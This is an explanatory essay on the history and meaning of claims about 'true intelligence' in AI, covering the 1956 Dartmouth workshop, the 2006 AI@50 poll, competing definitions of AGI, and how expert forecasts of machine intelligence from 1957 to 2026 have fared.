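# Will AI research produce true intelligence, and what would count as a revolution?

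## What "true intelligence" and "revolution" have meant

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. In July 2006 the college held a three-day anniversary conference, AI@50, subtitled "The Next Fifty Years". The programme lists five speakers who had been at the 1956 workshop, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for twenty-five young researchers to attend (Dartmouth College, 2006). The field had made plenty of progress worth celebrating, but no one had built what its founders set out to build.

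*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a funding request by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), starts from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". The proposers wanted ten men to work for two months on seven problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and self-improvement. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. Armstrong writes in *In the beginning Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* that he had known the proposal only for its absurd optimism, but was impressed when he read the rest of it. He thought the proposers were grappling with the right issues, given what anyone knew in 1955.

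The summer disappointed them. The Rockefeller Foundation granted half of the $14,000 they wanted, as Hertog (2026) recounts in the college's alumni magazine. John McCarthy, the mathematician who had organised the workshop, put more of the blame on the guests, who came at different times with their own research agendas. He had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI. In *It's a no-brainer*, a newspaper article on the workshop's anniversary, Bradbury (2006) quotes him explaining why none came: "AI was a lot harder to develop than was anticipated." In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account from October 2006, McCarthy wrote that the field needed new ideas and had no well-accepted plan for reaching human level.

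The field had produced programs for particular jobs. The most famous was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Brock Brower, a writer on AI who sat on the conference's steering committee, called it an "idiot savant" that could only play chess and had no mental state. James Moor, the philosopher who directed the conference, described the general problem in the student newspaper The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*. He said that researchers did some of the hard things early, while some of the easy things remained almost impossible. For example, you can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but it does not think about going up or down.

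### The poll

On the first day, the audience voted on twelve multiple-choice questions from the organisers, who never published the results. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained them and printed three in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. For one question, the audience chose the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years", 50 (41%) were for "never", and the other 23 were for fifty years or less.

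This vote is not a reliable measure of expert opinion. Luke Muehlhauser, writing in 2013 for MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that many of the voters were students. He also suspected that some voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness, which many people think no machine could have.

Answers to the neighbouring questions suggest that he was right about the wording. "Never" got 14% of the vote on when we would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 21% on a similar question about the brain's basic operations. The number of votes varied between questions, so the comparison is loose, but a fair share of voters seem to have believed that a machine could simulate human thought but never all of human intelligence. That belief makes sense only if intelligence includes something besides thought.

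Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, supports the same conclusion. They asked 170 respondents about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Only 4% ticked "never" when asked about an even chance of such machines, and 16.5% when asked about a 90% chance. The gap is large, but one should not make too much of it, because these were different people, many of them from conferences devoted to general AI.

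"Fifty years" can mean either 1956 to 2006, the period the conference looked back on, or 2006 to 2056, the period the voters were guessing about. Twenty years into the second period, the six people who answered "within 10 years" have been proved wrong, and nobody else's date has passed. Dartmouth's *What Must Remain Human?* conference (2026), held in October for the seventieth anniversary, turned to a different question. It was much more about what people must do in the presence of AI than about what AI can do.

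### Four readings of "true intelligence"

The people at AI@50 who said that real intelligence was missing had at least four different ideas of what it was. Evidence that settles the question for one idea may be irrelevant to another.

The most common meaning of "true intelligence" today is human-level performance across a wide range of tasks, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on earlier work at Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure it in ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst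 gaps, though both models are now old. By this definition, how a machine gets its results does not matter. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, writes that for weighing risks and benefits, we are mostly interested in what machines can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the same principle from an analysis of nine definitions of AGI.

Test scores and real work are direct evidence on this if people have done the same tasks for comparison, but there are two difficulties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that performance is only as general as the set of tasks, and that whoever makes the claim usually picks the set. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and available tools. Müller and Bostrom ran into this second problem when one of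 their experts replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was.

Both difficulties seem manageable, since an evaluator can fix the tasks in advance and say which humans are meant. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also gives the best reply to the sceptic, which is that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding some further ingredient of generality starts to look like metaphysics. Some people think AI already meets this standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, at least "by reasonable standards", a phrase quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) does not entail general intelligence,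 and that people had been redefining AGI to make it easier to reach. Years before AI@50, McCarthy similarly complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that slow progress had led many colleagues to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that excluded human-level AI.

A different view is that intelligence lies in learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined it in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns experience into new skills, adjusted for its built-in knowledge and abilities and for how unfamiliar the new problems are. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, the performance view rates them equal while Chollet's definition rates the first far higher. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and abandons generality altogether,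 arguing that human cognition is not really general either and that no system with finite resources could excel at everything. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

A high score alone is weak evidence of learning in this sense. One also has to know what the system had encountered before and how much practice it got, which is hard to find out for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Researchers have built formal measures and special tests to assess this kind of learning.

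Another meaning of "true intelligence" is thinking the way humans do. This mattered a good deal to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist was the main exhibit at the 1956 workshop. McCarthy recalled that they compared the program's output with records of students doing the same logic exercises, who were supposed to manipulate the symbols by the rules without understanding them. At AI@50, Pat Langley argued that the field should return to those psychological roots if it wanted human-level AI. Peter Norvig of Google was happy with whatever worked. His example was statistical software that translated between Arabic and English, from a research team in which nobody spoke Arabic. Right answers can't show whether a machine thinks as humans do, because quite different processes can give the same answer. Its mistakes and the inside of its network are better evidence. The difference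 also matters in practice, because a machine that reaches human results by other means may fail where no person would.

The last idea is that a truly intelligent machine would have a mind that understands. The journalist Bradbury describes McCarthy's "human-level AI" as "machines that really have a mind", but that phrase is Bradbury's own. McCarthy made the more modest complaint that programs lacked general common-sense knowledge, and wrote that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs". Understanding of this sort can be tested, for example with a question about Moor's stairway. Any current chatbot will explain what stairs are for, and will also say that it is a language model. It is harder to establish whether it knows this or merely repeats its training. It helps to look for a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that the system can use to predict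 what happens next.

If Brower's "mental state" meant conscious experience, there is no agreed test for it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human, but Bradbury cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the view that passing this test would not prove a machine conscious. Some of the people who voted "never" in 2006 probably had consciousness in mind, and no amount of progress on tasks will change their view.

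### "Heuristic", then and now

People often deny that AI is truly intelligent by saying that it only has heuristics. In 1956, the word was used to support the idea that machines could be intelligent.

The 1955 proposal explains why the founders wanted heuristics. If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it could in principle solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order. In practice this is hopeless, because with ten possible moves at each step, a ten-step proof is one of ten billion sequences. A heuristic was a rule of thumb for deciding which sequences to try, and in this sense good heuristics were a large part of intelligence. Newell and Simon built their programs around such rules. Marvin Minsky brought another to the workshop, for a program that would prove theorems in geometry. The program would draw the figure first and try to prove only statements that were true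 in the drawing. If two angles were plainly unequal on paper, it would not look for a proof that they were equal. McCarthy was still using the word this way decades later, when he announced a lecture at the University of Toronto. He wrote that heuristic problems arise when a program has enough knowledge to reach its goal but has to find the path through a "combinatorial maze of possibilities".

In today's arguments, "heuristic" is usually an accusation. It means a shortcut that gives right answers on familiar problems and fails when the problems change. For example, a pupil who has learned to add whenever an arithmetic question contains the word "altogether" will do well until a question uses the word but requires a different operation. Marcus makes a similar charge when he says that people mistake "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence" for the real thing. The obvious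 test is to alter the problems and see whether the score drops. A drop would count against the machine on the performance and learning readings, though perhaps less on the human-like one, since people often rely on shortcuts too.

### How a current model is made

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) treated the speed and memory of computers as a lesser obstacle than "our inability to write programs" that made full use of them. Current methods avoid that obstacle because nobody writes the rules.

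The core of a system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to guess each next word in a text (strictly, each next token, which may be a piece of a word). The network assigns every candidate a probability. If the actual next word had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Good guesses require grammar, many facts and some grasp of how an argument goes. Much of the present dispute is about whether that grasp counts as understanding.

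The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Lecture slides from NTNU (2024), a Norwegian university, describe the general cycle: take an action, record the result, modify the rules for acting, and repeat. For a language model, the action is a piece of writing. On a programming task, for example, the model makes many attempts, and a checker runs the code to see whether it works. The training program then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely next time. Where no automatic check exists, people or other models score the attempts. The model can learn methods this way that weren't in any text it could copy.

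Developers then use the model as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a goal and some tools, runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and repeats the process, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The model can read notes it wrote an hour earlier, but its parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so it does not learn on the job as a new employee would. This matters a good deal to anyone who thinks intelligence is learning.

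As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. Brower's first objection to Deep Blue, that it could do only one thing, does not apply to these systems. There has been little progress on his second objection, about the missing mental state, since he raised it.

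### Two readings of "revolution"

"Revolution" can mean a change of method within AI research, and one was well under way at AI@50. For decades much of the field had tried to write down knowledge in logic and have machines reason from it, an approach McCarthy still favoured. David Mumford told the conference that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle" logic. Eugene Charniak called his talk "Why Natural Language Processing is Now Statistical Natural Language Processing", and explained the change by saying that statistics worked. Neural networks have since taken over the field, though researchers were still debating that summer how far they would get. When McCarthy asked for new ideas, he was asking for another revolution of this kind. The history of the methods provides evidence on whether one has happened or still has to, because it shows how much of the progress came from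 new ideas and how much from scaling, which means giving broadly the same method more computing power and data.

The other meaning is a change in how a whole economy works. In 1979, McCarthy said that the computer revolution "hasn't happened yet", because computers had not affected life as electricity and cars had, according to TechRadar's *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the same division among forecasters. Some define the goal by what a machine can do, while others define it by measurable effects on the whole economy and speak of "transformative AI" when those effects are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

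Either kind of revolution can happen without the other. Statistics transformed research on language before 2006 without transforming the economy, and an economy might change enormously while firms only apply existing methods. An economic revolution also does not require true intelligence in any of the four senses. Saul Haydon Rowe, an executive at a firm whose software judged the tone of newspaper articles, told Bradbury in 2006 that much simpler technology than people supposed could solve many of the day's problems, and proposed to aim for 80% of what "a fully conscious AI system" would do. Conversely, a machine with a real mind might change very little if it cost more to run than the people it replaced. An economic revolution should be judged by what people do for a living, how much an hour of their work produces, and how far and how fast the technology spreads.

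## Predictions of machine intelligence since 1957 and how they turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, as sceptics often point out, and most of the early dates passed long ago. But some of the best-known quotations from that period look different in context. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how heavily to discount the forecasts being made at the time of his review.

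### The founders' forecasts

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He set no date for that. He also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Simon's most famous prediction is from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually quote this as a forecast of what surveys now call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Muehlhauser doubts that reading, because Simon went straight on to list the jobs that people would keep, which were face-to-face services and work in rough, unpredictable surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.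 If it still paid to employ people for those jobs, Simon was not predicting that machines would do every task more cheaply. His list of human jobs has proved much more accurate than his date, but he was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to produce an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. These events are not quite the same, but he placed them 20, 16 and 24 years away. Good also thought that the main problem was to match a small lizard. A machine with a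 baby's potential would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's potential only slightly more than that. Programs have since reached research mathematics without first matching a lizard's ability to move around, so he was wrong about the order as well as the dates.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, who was 33 and would live until 2016, said that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

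The most extravagant quotation attributed to Minsky may not be his, and either way it is poor evidence of what the field believed. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Another researcher complained that Darrach had invented many of his quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser can't establish what Minsky thought in 1970, because the earliest evidence he found for Minsky's more cautious view dates from 1981.

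John McCarthy seems to have changed his mind about how soon machines would be intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and he expected this to take between five and 500 years. That range, from 1982 to 2477, is so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong. But he had a serious point about the Einsteins, because if the next step depends on an idea that nobody has had, you can't predict when it will come from trends in computing power or funding.

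These men were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would have adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The fifty years ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the first two groups were too early by almost anyone's definition. The largest group was right, even though the whole field was supposedly promising thinking machines within a decade or two at the time.

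### When the hype stopped, and who made the forecasts

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failures had made them careful. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but he thinks it was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. One of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts he studied contains only three individual predictions of anything like HLMI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolations from the growth of computing power.

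For two decades most experts published no forecast of human-level AI, so it is hard to argue that they have always thought it was twenty years away.

The collection is also a poor sample. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 come from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI compiled the collection, and MIRI had links to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews. Searching among machine-learning researchers might have turned up quite different forecasts.

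Scientists who expected slow progress may also have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the 1955 proposers, was an exception. In 1961 he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success, and that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. He suspected that no single component of this computer would have a simple, describable function, and that it would be very hard to invent. His description fits modern neural networks reasonably well, although they run on fairly conventional chips. Shannon gave no date for human-level AI, so a list of dated forecasts omits one of the better predictions of the period.

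### The projections of 2006

At AI@50, the anniversary conference, several speakers said what they expected by 2056. Only twenty years have passed, so most judgments of these predictions are provisional.

McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge, another veteran of the 1956 workshop, expected computers to do more planning and to incorporate feelings by then, but still to fall short of human level. He was right about planning, which AI agents now do routinely. Chatbots can talk about feelings, though nobody knows whether they have any. His prediction that computers will still fall short of human level in 2056 is thirty years from being settled, but it now looks much less likely to come true than McCarthy's.

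Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. His prediction has no date by which it could be proved wrong, but the mathematical results of 2026 count against it unless by imagination he meant something other than coming up with new ideas. Ray Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off, and that the danger was political because the technology would give individuals and governments a great deal of power. He was vague about the timing, but of the five veterans he looks closest to right so far.

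In 2006, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would pass Turing's conversation test within 25 years, by 2031. Many at the conference disagreed. The result may depend on how expert the judges are and how long they have, but his prediction no longer seems rash.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked much larger numbers of researchers for their forecasts, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey and drew on the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares that survey of 738 participants with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 from six conferences and journals. Researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to the rest.

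The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations brought in 2,052 replies, 1,580 of which were used in the analysis. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

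| When researchers answered | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away | Even chance that machines can do every occupation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The two figures for 2022 presumably differ because of rounding. Grace and colleagues print 2060, but they also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which makes it 2059, the year Portfolio gives.

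The last column is much stranger. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in 2024 the researchers predicted that machines would reach the occupation milestone 56 years after the task milestone, and in 2023 they predicted a gap of about 70 years. For both questions, they were told to consider only what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap.

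Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without serious disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone picturing a very capable machine.

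Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of its happening within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first group put an even chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. To get it, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

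So it would be a mistake to rely on 2042, or on any other single year in the table. A researcher's date can move by half a century when the question says "occupations" instead of "tasks", so few researchers can be working from a detailed model. The change over time is more trustworthy, because the surveys kept much the same wording and mix of questions. Good kept placing his event about twenty years away as he got older, whereas the researchers' forecasts for HLMI went from 45 years away to 18 in eight years. The biggest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

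### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the previous eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected the least progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests treating their "six months" as six to eighteen.

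He expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. First, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he projected gains in percentage points, although low scores on these tests tend to grow by ratios, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

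The largest miss was on famous open problems. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though he adds that formal validation could take several years. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

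Other forecasters did only slightly better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a regular survey of experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the wave of results. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

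Forecasts of AI progress on practical software work have also been too conservative. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts guessing in January that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By early March, one model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's uncertainty range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour figure is a rough estimate, but she thought her forecast already looked much too conservative.

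In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it broadly right, though he wrote it two years before most people had ever talked to a chatbot. Among the mistakes it lists, he expected AI to win at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The blog's author was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

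### Forecasts of impact that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and that the profession would be finished. There are still many radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

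Hinton explained his mistake in an interview in June 2026. Much of the cost of a scan is the radiologist's time, so when AI made the reading faster and cheaper, hospitals did more scans. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still maintains that AI is taking over the work of interpreting scans, and says around a hundred systems for it have federal approval. His error was mainly about what the job involved and the demand for it, so a better understanding of neural networks would not have helped.

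Driverless vehicles have also been slow to arrive, and researchers have adjusted their forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers later than those surveyed in 2016 did. The forecasts for surgeons and shop assistants also moved later. Of the four occupations in the surveys, the forecast moved earlier only for AI researchers.

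AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and graded four as misses, including Hinton's. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by then, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing claims. Some of the misses were also close. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. Amodei's prediction was roughly right for his own company, but wrong for the whole industry,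 which changes more slowly.

Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI were right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who said it would transform the world have not yet appeared. This is consistent with the views of Todd and most other forecasters, who had expected no large effects on employment or output by now.

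### Current forecasts

Current forecasts run from next year to the second half of the century, partly because they are about different things.

LEAP's definition of AGI is among the more demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

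The 2050 figure assumes that AGI comes this century. These answers leave a 20% chance that it doesn't, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which on these answers happens in the late 2050s. Combining medians like this is rough, but allowing for that 20% can only make the date later.

The same panel of experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the level predicted for the end of 2026.

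Amateur and independent forecasters tend to give earlier dates. In early 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The same article misdates the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so these figures may need checking, but they agree with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds of AGI by 2034, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Unlike Hinton's forecast, it separately estimates the further delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, with even odds that this delay lasts less than ten years.

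The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, predicts the earliest dates of all. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI surpassing the human level in mid-2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 the team judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, and moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. The team then began to move its dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This means AI good enough at coding that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

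Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by 10 November all of the forecasters on their team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They describe this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team in the world without AI. The forecasters changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of this milestone in 2027 at somewhat under half.

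Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the time-horizon charts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If he is right, AI will take longer to replace human researchers than Lifland and his colleagues expect.

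Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has said that human-level AI is several decades away, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 researchers, defining AGI as at least matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% said, like McCarthy, that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

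### What past errors can justify

The founders' failures are weak grounds for dismissing today's forecasts. Only a handful of people made those predictions, and they had a theory but almost no data on progress. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Chess turned out to need very little of what people use for other tasks. Anyone who now infers from the Riemann hypothesis that AI will soon do everything else risks making the same mistake, though the risk is lower than in 1957 because the same models also write software and answer legal questions.

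The recent errors justify wide margins on forecasts. Researchers were off by 28 years on the mathematics question, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates by years, in both directions, within one year. The errors also justify forecasting ability and impact separately, since forecasters have lately expected gains in ability too late and, where they made bold claims, expected impact too early.

So far, track records don't show whose AGI forecasts to believe. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. Erdil and Lifland can expect similar scores next year and still disagree by a decade or more about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how closely benchmark scores relate to the ability to replace a person at work.

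## What AI systems could do, from 1956 to 2026

Every generation of AI systems has done things that people thought required intelligence, but until recently each one eventually stopped improving. They stopped for different reasons, which bear on whether the present systems will stop improving too.

### Search

The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw, could only prove theorems in elementary logic. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for statements that implied it, until it reached an axiom or an earlier theorem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

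Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was supposed to work on any subject. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but his car needs a new battery, so he now has to find a garage. GPS eventually solved eleven kinds of problem, including river-crossing puzzles and simple integrals. But a person first had to describe each one in terms of objects, actions and differences, which is often most of the work of solving a problem. Its inventors gave it up as overambitious in 1967, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

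Both programs ran into the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* choices at each move and looks *d* moves ahead, there are *b^d* possible lines of play. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one, gives 35^6, or about 1.8 billion positions. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about nine seconds to look six moves ahead, three hours for eight, 160 days for ten and more than 500 years for twelve. A machine a thousand times as fast would get only about two moves further in the same time.

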